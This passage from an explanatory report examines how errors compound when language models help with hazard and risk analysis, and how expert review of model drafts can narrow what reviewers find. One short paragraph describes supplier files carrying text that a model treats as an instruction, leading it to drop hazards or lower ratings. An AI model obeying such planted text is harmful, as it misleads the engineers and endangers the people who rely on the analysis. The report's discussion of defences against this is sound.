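The multiplication is correct if each rate describes the risks that reached that step. Often a team has only rates from separate tests, such as a ranking test on a complete list that experts wrote. Multiplying those rates assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the later steps would lose only risks that the model had already missed, 70% of risks get through. If no risk would be lost at more than one step, the losses add up to 30 + 5 + 20 + 30 = 85%, and only 15% get through.

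Some overlap is likely, because an unfamiliar hazard is probably harder to find, to rank and to mitigate. In this invented example, half the risks are familiar and half are not, and the average rates are the same as before:

| Risks | Found | Kept | Ranked high enough | Mitigated | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
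| Average | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The overall result is better than 0.37, but only about one in eight unfamiliar risks gets through. A company can check whether its own pipeline has this problem by saving the output of every step and tracing the known risks of an old project through those outputs.

### Repeated runs and voting

The obvious remedy for missed risks is to run the model again and combine the lists. Suppose a model never finds 25% of the risks, and finds each of the others with probability 0.8 in every run. One run then finds 60% of all risks. The last column shows what would happen if the model instead had a 60% chance of finding any risk in any run:

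| Runs | Found, if 25% are invisible | Found, if none are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 99.0% |

Five runs come within a fraction of a percentage point of finding 75% of the risks, and no number of runs can find more than 75%. A team that sees almost nothing new after the third run may conclude that the list is complete. Capture-recapture would support that mistake because it cannot count risks that neither run can find. It would estimate 75 risks when there are 100.

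A team that runs the model five times can vote on the risks, keeping only those that appear in at least three runs, or combine the lists, keeping every risk that appears at least once. If a risk has a 0.8 chance of appearing in each run, voting keeps it 94% of the time. If the chance is 0.3, voting keeps it only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Combining the lists would keep that risk 83% of the time, but would be just as likely to keep a false alarm that appears equally often.

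For scores, voting settles on whatever the model says most often. If it wrongly rates a serious car hazard as QM in 60% of runs, a majority of five runs will be wrong 68% of the time, and more runs make it worse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* makes the same point in general terms: with enough samples from one model, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

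effective votes = votes / (1 + (votes − 1) × correlation)

In the example with invisible risks, the correlation between two runs is 0.5, so five runs count as about 1.7 independent votes and a thousand as just under 2. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation in a vote. It doesn't give the share of risks found, since two truly independent runs would find 84% of them.

Voting among repeated samples works when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so the correct answer may win with less than half the votes. A controllability rating has only four possible values, so wrong answers have far fewer ways to differ.

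Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer. The paper argues that the models' combined knowledge is much greater than the vote suggests, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because if the questions had four options each, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

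*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that adding correlated models can stop reducing errors, and proposes choosing models by the information they add to the group.

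Suppose model A finds 70 of 100 risks. Model B finds 65, but 62 of them are already on A's list, so together they find 73. Model C finds only 50, but A has only 30 of those, so A and C together find 90. C is the better model to pair with A, even though it finds fewer risks on its own than B. To find this out, the company needs to test the models on a finished analysis whose risks are known, because accuracy on a public benchmark doesn't show which risks each model misses.

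### Several agents, one model

The agents in a multi-agent system usually share one model, so they are less independent than the members of a committee. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same model have correlated weaknesses and fail on the same input. In the paper's example, a bank has five fraud detection agents, all adapted from one base model. A new kind of fraud uses a phrase that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

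Assigning agents different professional roles doesn't remove the shared weakness. A prompt that begins "you are a lawyer" changes which associations the model produces first, so a legal agent may well list liability risks that a technical agent omits. But both agents draw on the same training, which limits how much their lists can differ. This fits the results from the simulated cybersecurity experts described earlier, whose estimates varied more between models than between personas. Using different base models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it because, as Reid and colleagues point out, these models often share training data and are trained with similar methods.

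Conformity bias looks much like a monoculture from outside, but it arises because the agents influence each other. One agent states an error confidently, others agree, and their growing agreement puts more pressure on the rest. Hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have finished prevents this, but it has no effect on a monoculture, where the agents would have made the same mistake alone. Reid and colleagues also note that conformity is more likely when no agent is assigned to challenge the others. Adding a critic can help, though a critic on the same model may miss the same errors.

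Their report uses invented examples and gives no failure rates, so it explains how these failures can happen but not how often they do.

### What gets lost between steps

A gap in the system description, such as the missing parents in the chatbot example, does the most damage because every later step depends on that description. Models also leave out facts they were given. Wu and colleagues found that models' descriptions of car hazards often omitted bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. These conditions matter for the ratings that follow, and one wrong controllability rating is enough to change the ASIL.

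A strong model can fill some gaps by itself. It will probably account for access controls even if nobody mentions them, but it has no way to infer that this hospital's pharmacist leaves at five. Words can also change meaning between agents. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that runs a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning still fragile but no longer failing. The agent that writes public announcements interprets this as "repaired" and tells residents to use electricity as normal, which causes a second blackout. "Pharmacist on call" could cause a similar error if the scoring agent took it to mean that someone was available at night.

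Merging lists removes risks in a less visible way. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the July 2026 study of an STPA tool, describes software that ignores filler words and treats two entries as the same if they share more than 40% of the distinct words across both. By that rule, "wrong dose for a child" matches "wrong dose for an adult", because they share two of four distinct words. "Overdose in paediatric patients" doesn't match the first entry because they share no words.

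When the researchers compared the outputs of several models, matching by words paired 22% of the unsafe control actions, while matching by meaning paired 75%. Nobody checked by hand which pairs were correct, so the higher figure may include different risks that sound alike. This tool uses the matches to report disagreement between models, but a pipeline that deleted every supposed duplicate, or every entry without a match, would lose risks through matching errors.

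### When a later step trusts an earlier one

A false warning and a false reassurance affect a model very differently. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions along with notes in the style of a code-checking tool. The functions came from 916 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Some vulnerable functions came with a false note that the missing safety check was present, and some fixed functions came with a false note that an existing check was missing.

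DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false reassurances about the same operations. The largest such drop among the 11 model configurations was 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. A reassurance seems instead to steer the model away from the operations it describes.

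The models could have caught many of these errors. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then ran the audit again on new functions, with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. Detection under false reassurances rose from 54% to 66%. For a second model it rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the reassurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points at first, but a repeat on other functions showed no significant gain.

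Separate checks require extra calls, and the same model also rejected 45% of the true warnings. Deleting every rejected entry could therefore lose real risks, so it is safer to keep those entries and mark them as rejected.

For risk assessment, this suggests checking safeguards before hazards, because a scoring agent may lower a hazard's likelihood because of an invented safeguard, like the relief valve mentioned earlier. This is an inference from a study of short code snippets that used models from four Chinese companies. Nobody has run the same test on hazard lists, and an agent may treat notes from another agent differently from notes from a tool.

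Outside documents can also introduce errors into the chain. A supplier's file may contain text that a model treats as an instruction, causing it to omit a hazard or lower a rating. Reassuring sales language could unintentionally have a similar effect. Later agents receive only the altered result, so the error is hard to trace.

The same problem arises when a provider updates a model or a colleague edits a prompt and, as in the earlier case, the tool keeps no record of the change.

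### Applying hazard analysis to the tool itself

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues address several of these failures by applying STPA to their own STPA tool, which they call meta-STPA. The controllers in the analysis include the model, the automatic checks, the software that compares several models, and the engineer. One unsafe control action is exporting a report while errors remain. Zafar, Carella and Mata of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, had already used STPA to identify risks of using language models in safety engineering, although Tetteh and colleagues present this as a question the field had skipped.

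The result is 29 principles. Of these, 21 tell the model how to write an analysis, for instance to consider interactions between components, state its confidence and never invent a standard. The other eight govern the software around it, and each has an enforcement point in the code:

| Principle | Enforcement |
|---|---|
| Log every model call | A log line with the time, step, model and a hash of the prompt and answer |
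| Record every run | A file with the inputs and settings |
| Fix the model version | The model's identifier in that file |
| Keep little sensitive text | Hashes instead of full text by default |
| Fix the principles | A hash of the list of principles |
| Compare findings by meaning | Software that matches the models' outputs |
| Check before export | No PDF or email while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a reason |
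| Distrust submitted text | System descriptions count as data, never as instructions |

A hash is a short code that changes whenever the text changes. It can prove that someone edited a prompt, but an investigator needs the original text to know what the prompt said. The export rule also has a gap, because the tool always writes a plain-text report so that engineers can repair a failed analysis, and nothing stops them from forwarding it.

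The tool also limits what the model can skip. Ordinary code creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees completeness only for the listed controllers and commands, and the model helps to write that list. On three ordinary systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 183. When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight unusable answers, the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The failures are recorded in the log, but someone who reads only the analysis could mistake them for judgements that there is no hazard.

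The researchers tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations or skipping types of unsafe control action. The average score rose from 1.03 without principles to 1.85 with the 21 writing principles, on a scale from 0 to 2. A general list of principles for a helpful and honest assistant had almost no effect (1.05). Adding the eight governance principles made no significant difference, as expected, since they govern logging and export rather than single answers. The test shows that specific instructions make a model follow good practice more often, but not that the analyses contain more real hazards. No safety engineers have independently graded them.

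When Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool, their output covered all eight governance principles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. But the prompt already contained all eight, in several cases with an instruction to list the matching hazard. This weakens Tetteh and colleagues' evidence that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design. The prompt also contained the principles in their successful repeat on a code review tool. The GPT pair's coverage of six principles in a run without any in the prompt is better evidence. Coverage itself is a rough measure, because the software only searches the text for certain phrases.

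Description length also mattered, but longer descriptions didn't always lead to broader coverage. Descriptions of the same components in 66, 227 and 490 words led to analyses that covered four, three and eight governance principles, respectively. Part of the increase to eight may come from the greater amount of text, which gives the phrase search more to match. Still, the shortest description didn't mention the comparison of several models, so the analysis missed the hazard in it.

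### Does dividing the task help?

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from Fraunhofer IKS, describes a workflow that places its main check where an omission does the most damage. A model first expands a short account of a system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. An engineer reviews these, and only then does the model propose hazards, using safety documents that the software retrieves. The meta-STPA tool can also pause for review after each step, but its automatic checks mostly concern form, such as vague wording or a missing link between a hazard and a loss. These checks cannot detect that nobody mentioned parents, though an engineer who knows who uses the chatbot might.

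In a limited test on a manufacturing task shared by people and machines, the staged workflow produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than one made by experts alone. The abstract gives no numbers, so the size of these differences is unknown. Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* page describes the institute's related hazard analysis tool as a proof of concept.

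Drammeh's *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* makes a much stronger claim for dividing the work. A model had to recommend a repair after a faulty update to a login service. The share of answers that counted as actionable rose from 1.7% with a single prompt to 100% with separate prompts for diagnosis, repair and risk. The 116 runs with separate prompts all received the same quality score.

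The model was TinyLlama, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is very small by current standards. It may struggle with three tasks in one prompt that a larger model handles easily, and Drammeh expects that the gap may narrow. Every run used the same incident, and no engineer graded the answers. Answers scored higher if they contained version numbers, command names and words from the known solution.

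The prompts also gave the two arrangements unequal help. The repair agent's prompt requires version numbers and gives "kubectl", a command-line tool, as an example, and the scoring software looks for both. The single prompt asks only for specific commands. Even the "100% actionable" answers averaged only 0.42 out of 1 for correctness, where 0.50 means an answer addresses the symptom but not the cause. They still counted as actionable because every answer received 0.40 points just for being technically possible, and the threshold was 0.50. The identical scores are also odd because the model's settings allowed random variation, so someone should check the published outputs for fixed text or a scoring fault.

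Dividing a task probably helps in some cases. Qi and colleagues also got better STPA results by working one step at a time than by using a single prompt. But each division adds a hand-off, and a study with one incident cannot show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. A more useful test would run both arrangements on a current model with the same facts and examples, and plant an error in the first agent's answer to see whether the later agents detect it.

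## What happens to experts' judgement when they review a model's draft?

People who review a model's draft tend to accept some wrong entries and may also overlook risks that the draft leaves out. Small experiments have measured how often reviewers accept false entries. The most detailed account of what reviewers overlook is a theory from March 2026. In this theory, an expert who checks a model's draft can end up with a worse list of hazards than an expert who works alone. However, the theory's numbers are assumptions, and some of its calculations are wrong.

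Two known tendencies, automation bias and anchoring, may affect experts who review a model's draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it left out. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first estimate they see, even when they have good reason to move further away. Suppose the draft for the hospital chatbot rates the harm from a wrong dose for a child at 4 out of 10. A pharmacist who would have said 8 on her own may settle on 6 because of anchoring. If the draft doesn't mention children at all and she approves it anyway, the cause may be automation bias.

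### Students who checked threats with ChatGPT

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied how people decide whether the threats on a list are real. The paper is a registered report, meaning the researchers published their plan before running the main experiment. The report includes a pilot with 41 computer science master's students, who received four and a half hours of training.

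Each student read about two common tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a system that manages software across many computers. Each task came with five real threats and five the researchers had made up, and the students had to select the real ones. Some worked from the descriptions alone, while others also had a data-flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, or both. The students who had the model's advice wrote their own prompts around a text the researchers supplied.

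The last column of this table adds the real threats that the students selected to the false ones that they left out:

| Material | Real threats selected, of 10 | False threats selected, of 10 | Correct decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Description and diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Description and model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Description, diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

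Students with the model selected more real threats and more false ones. Among students without a diagram, those with the model selected 2 more real threats and 1.6 more false ones, so they made only 0.4 more correct decisions. A team that worries more about missing threats than about wasted work would probably consider that an improvement. Students with both the diagram and the model did hardly better than someone who selected every threat, who would make 10 correct decisions. With about ten students per group, chance may explain part of these differences.

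All 21 students with access to the model took the first advice it generated. Ten were new to security, nine had attended some lectures and two had practical experience, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a senior analyst would treat the same advice. Ten of the 21 called the advice useful for the GitHub threats, and 14 called it useful for the Kubernetes threats.

The record behind "took the first advice" may also be incomplete. The researchers describe recording the exchange with the model for every threat that a student selected as real. If a student disagreed with the model that a threat was realistic and left it unselected, that disagreement may not appear in the record. The poster *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024) reports that ChatGPT rated false threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. If it had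 done so every time in this pilot and the students had always followed it, they would have selected all ten false threats. They selected between four and eight on average, so either the model or the students rejected some of them.

At least one of the "false" threats is debatable. In it, an attacker with no account or privileges submits code to the GitHub repository. The researchers marked this false in their answer key because owners can set branch protection rules that block such changes. A cautious analyst might still keep the threat on the list until someone had confirmed that this repository's owner had set those rules.

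Mbaka (2025) gives the main results of the full experiment in a set of slides, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*. Some additional material was no better than none, and more material was no better than some. The slides contain no figures and don't specify whether the participants were professionals, although the plan was to recruit professionals. The advice may still have had an effect. In the pilot, students who had the model as well as a description selected many more threats than those with only a description, but a measure of overall accuracy would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

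This kind of experiment can't measure what a draft leaves out, because the students judged a fixed list and could not add to it.

### Experts who left the categories alone

Experienced professionals are less easily misled about individual threats, but they may still overlook mistakes in the details. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat modelling tool built at the bank JP Morgan Chase. The tool turns a system diagram into a list of threats, assigns each threat to one or more STRIDE categories, and marks whether it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Eight of the bank's security experts volunteered to review the tool's output, which GPT-4-Turbo generated. Each reviewed the output for one real banking system, for which they had already written a threat model by hand.

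The experts judged 85 of the 246 threats the tool produced (35%) to be false positives, meaning threats that did not exist or were impossible. They could also correct the categories, but seven of the eight experts made no changes. Each threat involves nine yes-or-no decisions (six STRIDE categories and three properties of data), so these seven left about 1,900 decisions as they were. The eighth changed 23% of the STRIDE decisions for his or her system.

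Crossman and colleagues take this to mean that the experts saw little or no need for changes. That may be right, but an expert who never looked at the categories would have produced the same result. The study used the experts' corrections as the correct answers, so every category that an expert ignored counted as correct. The eighth expert's system may also have been no harder to classify than the others, and that expert may have checked more carefully. Models and experts have often disagreed about STRIDE categories and severity scores in other studies, so 1,900 decisions without a mistake would be surprising.

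The form may explain part of the difference between the two results. The experts had to decide whether each threat was a false positive, but the categories were already filled in, and an expert who did nothing approved them. Researchers could test this by changing one category in ten to an obviously wrong one before the review. If the experts corrected nearly all of these but left the other categories unchanged, that would be much better evidence that they agreed with those.

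Judging whether a threat sounds realistic is not enough either. The experts agreed that 16 of the 85 false positives were realistic, so a reviewer who checked only for realism would keep those 16. Perhaps the experts meant that such attacks happen elsewhere but were impossible in this system.

The study also does not show how many threats the tool's lists missed. The experts' earlier threat models could have helped to measure this, but Crossman and colleagues chose not to use them as a reference because the bank's experts did not follow a standard format. The experts had also studied their systems before they saw the draft. A reviewer who starts with the draft has no list of their own to compare it with, and may notice fewer omissions.

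Siddique reports that in a larger field experiment from 2023, with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He considers this direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether AI helps. It seems better evidence that the task matters, because the same experiment found improvements on tasks within the AI's abilities. To show that the way they work together matters, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change the order in which people and AI work.

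### The competence shadow

Siddique offers a theory of why reviewing a model's draft should be worse than starting from nothing. He argues that gaps in the model's knowledge narrow what the reviewer thinks about, even if the draft is entirely correct, and calls this effect the "competence shadow". He describes four mechanisms and assigns each a number, which he chose as a plausible value for a moderate effect.

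The first mechanism is scope framing. A draft sorts hazards into categories, and the reviewer finds it easier to think of more hazards in those categories than of hazards that need a new one. In his example, a draft for a robot that cares for elderly people covers mechanical failures and collisions but not how someone with dementia might behave around it. He assumes that a reviewer affected by this framing could still think of 80% of the possible failures.

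Reviewers also put more effort into checking the draft's entries than into searching for risks it missed. Checking forty entries has a clear end and each one ticked off looks like progress, whereas the search has no clear end and may find nothing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort. His calculation uses 70%, which leaves 30% for their own search.

A reviewer who thinks of a new hazard may doubt it because the model did not mention it, whereas a hazard on both her list and the model's seems confirmed. Siddique calls this confidence asymmetry and assumes that she keeps 70% of the new hazards she finds.

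Finally, a manager who sees a model produce a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule. Crossman and colleagues say that Auspex takes minutes to do work that takes weeks or months by hand. Siddique gives the example of a cut from 40 hours to 24.

He then multiplies the four numbers:

share of ability kept = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10

A reviewer with the draft in front of her would therefore have only a tenth of her usual chance of finding a risk that the model missed. The formula for serial review, in which the model drafts and one expert checks, is:

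expected quality = m + (1 − m) × r × h

Here m is the share of all real risks that the model finds, h is the share that the expert would find alone, and r is the share of ability that she keeps. Siddique sets m to 0.65 and h to 0.85:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The expert alone would have found 85% of the risks. With the model's help, the final list contains 68%. This table adds the mechanisms one at a time:

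| Mechanism added | Chance that the reviewer finds a risk the model missed | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Scope framing | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Uneven attention | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Doubt about new findings | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Less time | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Most of the loss comes from uneven attention. Cutting the schedule adds only two percentage points to the loss, because by then the reviewer contributes very little.

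### Three alternatives to serial review

In independent analysis, experts and model work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst merges the lists. The draft then can't frame anyone's thinking, and only the pressure of time remains. Siddique allows for shared blind spots with two more numbers. One reading of them is that all assessors either find or miss the same 30% of the risks together (c = 0.3), and that they miss 40% of those (s = 0.4). With n experts, the formula is:

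expected quality = 1 − c × s − (1 − c) × (1 − h)^n × (1 − m)

For three experts, the result is 0.88.

In the arrangement that Siddique calls human-initiated exploration, the expert writes her own list first and then asks the model what is missing. She accepts a share a of its suggestions (0.7), and her list limits the model's search by a factor b (0.3):

expected quality = h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − b) × m = 0.90

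Finally, the expert can do all the safety reasoning herself and use the model only for formatting, templates and cross-references to standards. Quality is then 0.84, slightly below the expert's own 0.85, because some supposedly clerical tasks affect the content. For example, a model filling in a template might shorten "the patient takes warfarin" to "the patient takes medication". Siddique assumes this arrangement still saves 30% of the time spent on clerical work.

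### Checking the calculation

The published comparison is unfair because it has one expert in serial review and three in independent analysis. With three reviewers, Siddique's formula for serial review gives 0.73 instead of 0.68. With one expert, his formula for independent analysis gives 0.84, less than the 0.85 the expert would find alone. That is impossible, because the merged list includes everything the expert found.

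The cause is that he subtracts shared blind spots from independent analysis and from nothing else. If every assessor misses 12% of the risks (0.3 × 0.4), the expert working alone misses them too. For a fair comparison, we can take one expert in each arrangement and apply the blind spots either to all of them or to none:

| Arrangement | Published | One expert, no shared blind spots | One expert, shared blind spots |
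|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Serial review | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Independent analysis | 0.88 (three experts) | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Expert first, then model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Serial review still comes last after the correction, so Siddique's main conclusion does not depend on this mistake. But independent analysis now ranks above the arrangement in which the expert goes first, the reverse of their order in the published table.

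Lack of time is a more serious problem when the expert goes first. Siddique writes that a shorter schedule also affects the expert's initial analysis, but he leaves this out of the formula. If she loses 40% of her time, as in serial review, she finds 51% of the risks by herself and the final quality is 0.67, marginally worse than serial review. If she loses only 15%, the final quality is 0.81. Asking the expert to go first therefore helps only if the manager gives her enough time for her own analysis.

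Another error affects the rule that a company would be most likely to use. Siddique derives the lowest value of m at which serial review does no harm:

m = h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × h)

He gives the result as 0.74, but with his values the formula gives 0.84. A threshold of 0.74 would be correct if the reviewer kept about half of her ability instead of a tenth. A company that bought a model with a recall of 0.74 based on the published figure would get a quality of about 0.76, well below 0.85. The corrected threshold means that if reviewers add almost nothing, the draft has to be about as good as the expert.

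### How much depends on the assumed values?

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, and he calls for experiments to do so. He also claims that his qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but that depends on how wide the range is. With a model that finds 65% of the risks, serial review is as good as the expert working alone when the reviewer keeps 67% of her ability. If the separate effects of framing, attention and self-doubt leave her with 95%, 80% and 95% of her ability, and nobody shortens the schedule, she keeps 72% overall and the quality is 0.86. Under the theory, serial review would then be better than working alone.

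The number for attention is especially doubtful. Siddique multiplies by 0.3, which treats 30% of the time as 30% of the ability. People usually find the obvious risks early and the obscure ones late, so the first hours should count for more. Suppose an expert finds the same proportion of the remaining risks each hour. If she would find 85% of the risks in the full time, she would find 29% in the 18% of that time left for her own search (30% of 60%), compared with 15% by Siddique's method. With framing and self-doubt included, this correction raises the quality of serial review from 0.68 to 0.71, which is not enough on its own to make serial review a good choice.

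A draft may also widen a reviewer's thinking, as ChatGPT's explanations did for Diemert and Weber. Siddique's formula cannot represent this benefit because none of its four factors can exceed 1. He suspects that the draft's effects change with practice, as reviewers first learn to compensate for its influence and later become complacent.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, because "quality" here means the recall of the final list. This favours independent analysis, because the merged list contains every expert's false alarms as well as the model's, and somebody has to remove them.

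Siddique also assumes that reviewers keep every real risk that the model found. The experts at JP Morgan Chase rejected about a third of the threats they saw, and some of those rejections may have been mistakes. If a reviewer deletes a tenth of the real risks in the draft, the quality of serial review falls from 0.68 to 0.61. A lead analyst who merges independent lists could also delete real risks, so it is unclear which arrangement would lose more quality.

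### The case for serial review

Someone who favours serial review can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. The 0.85 for an expert working alone looks too high, given that two hospital teams each listed only a third of the failures on the other's list. If an expert finds 50% of the risks alone and the model finds 65%, serial review gives 0.67 even with all four mechanisms at full strength, so the draft would raise quality considerably. Mbaka and Tuma's pilot fits this case, since inexperienced students recognised more real threats with the model than without it.

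Better models help too. A model that finds 90% of the risks would give 0.91 under serial review, compared with 0.85 for the expert alone. In the test with the mock bank, ThreMoLIA covered 86% of the known vulnerabilities in its best single run, above the corrected threshold of 0.84. However, the threshold assumes an expert who would have found 85% of the same flaws, and no experts took that test.

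The argument for reviewing a model's draft is strongest for organisations that have no safety expert, or too few hours for a full analysis. Siddique compares this serial review with analysis by an expert who has all the time she needs, but a small clinic may have to choose between a reviewed draft and no analysis.

Even so, two lists of the same quality can omit very different risks. Under serial review, nearly all the risks missing from the final list were also missing from the model's draft. If the model's draft leaves out parents who ask on behalf of their children, every hospital that starts from it is likely to miss them. Experts who work alone also overlook risks, but a pharmacist in one hospital and a nurse in another will probably overlook different ones, and each hospital can learn from the other's incidents. An average of 0.91 therefore doesn't guarantee that the hospitals are safer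 as a group.

### Measuring what reviewers overlook

An experiment could measure the disputed effect. Researchers would take a system with well-understood hazards, prepare a good draft hazard list and remove several hazards from the list. Half of the engineers would review the draft, and the other half would write their own list from the system description. The researchers would count how many people in each group listed the removed hazards.

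If Siddique's values are right, about 17 of 20 engineers working alone would list a given removed hazard, but only about two of 20 with the draft would. A difference that large would show up even in a small study. It also seems larger than one would expect from the 19-point drop among the consultants, although their tasks were different.

If about 12 of the 20 reviewers listed the removed hazard, serial review with a model that finds 65% of the risks would do no worse than an expert alone. The researchers would have to remove several hazards of different kinds, because a reviewer might notice that an obvious one, such as a wrong dose, was missing and still not think of the parents. They should also give both groups the same amount of time, then repeat the test with less time for the reviewers. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the draft or the deadline caused the omissions.

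## How should experts be kept in the loop?

Experts assessing a single system that could seriously hurt people should write their own list of risks before they see the model's. A company that makes thousands of small product changes a year can't have experts do this for every change, so it has to let software clear the harmless ones and then check a random sample of the cleared cases to find out how often the software is wrong. Both approaches are supported more by reasoning about where errors arise than by trials.

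| Arrangement | Main cost | Protects against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts first, model second | A full expert analysis, plus time to go through the model's additions | A draft that narrows the experts' search | Good suggestions that the experts dismiss, shared blind spots |
| Separate work, then merging | The same, plus time to match entries and remove false alarms | The same, and an expert list that narrows the model's search | Matching errors, shared blind spots |
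| Expert checks at chosen steps | A few hours per check | Early mistakes that spread to later steps | Mistakes at steps that nobody checks |
| Automatic clearance with escalation | Little per case, once people have written the rules | Experts with too many cases to look at any of them properly | Every serious case that the software clears |
| Audit of a random sample | A fixed number of full reviews | An error rate that nobody knows | Harm from wrongly cleared cases outside the sample |

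### Who writes the first list

Experts do the same work to list risks whether or not the model sees their list. If a hospital pharmacist gives the model her list, the model can concentrate on the gaps, but it may also stay within her categories. If the model works without her list, she can use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many risks both have missed. Running a model costs little, so the hospital can do both. The pharmacist saves her list, and the model is run once with only the system description and once with both the description and her list, the second time to list missing risks.

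An expert's time is expensive, but even a short session on her own before she sees the model's list would help. Suppose she would find 85% of the risks in a full analysis, and finds the same proportion of the remaining risks every hour. She would then find 38% in the first quarter of the time. If the model finds 65% and its misses are independent of hers, the two lists together contain 78%, and she still has three quarters of her time to check entries and look for more. Siddique assumed the 85% and 65% in his theory of the competence shadow. The combined share would be lower if she and the model tended to miss the same risks. A hospital with only one day for the assessment could still have her work without the model for the first two hours.

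### What twelve experts wanted from a model

Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues asked twelve specialists to try a model on a project with driverless forestry machines and drones (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, 2025). Four specialised in cybersecurity, three in safety and five in both. The model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023 that the researchers could run on their own computers, so no confidential data had to leave the project. It could search 33 documents, including a finished risk assessment from the railway industry.

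Each specialist had 10 to 15 minutes to ask for any help they would want in a risk assessment. Identifying threats and identifying primary assets (the core functions that need protection) each came up seven times, but the researchers had offered a ready-made first prompt for identifying primary assets. Questions about how the system works came up five times, and general look-ups four times. The paper lists ten kinds of request, and none is for a risk score, although experts in earlier interviews had said they wanted help with severity and likelihood.

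The specialists also judged a complete risk assessment the model had written, and none of them considered it trustworthy. Eight found inaccurate parts, and nine said it lacked information they expected, such as a system description or a diagram. The figures for potential damage and risk level seemed arbitrary, often without a reason that made sense to the specialists. Still, seven thought that parts such as the threat actors and attack scenarios could appear in a real assessment for the project.

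Nine of the twelve experts saw a benefit in having the model criticise assessments people had already written, for instance by pointing out gaps in the planned protection. Four liked the idea of brainstorming with it. The experts kept the job of deciding whether an assessment is correct. One specialist with 30 years of experience called the tool dangerous when used by someone who knows little about cybersecurity and trusts it blindly, but saw some value in its generic entries because specialists can miss the obvious.

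These preferences favour having experts go first, but they are opinions formed after 15 minutes with an old model. A current model would probably write a better document, so the verdict on trustworthiness may be out of date. Gültekin and colleagues also didn't count how many real gaps the model found when it criticised an assessment. Some specialists expected this check to make them more confident in their own work. That could backfire, because if the model misses the same risk as the expert, it won't flag the gap, and she may stop looking.

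### Checks at chosen steps

Gültekin and colleagues propose a pipeline of specialised agents in which an expert checks the list of risks before the next agent calculates the risk levels. They have not tested it. The pipeline would take less work than a full expert analysis, but each check is a small serial review and has the same weaknesses as a larger one.

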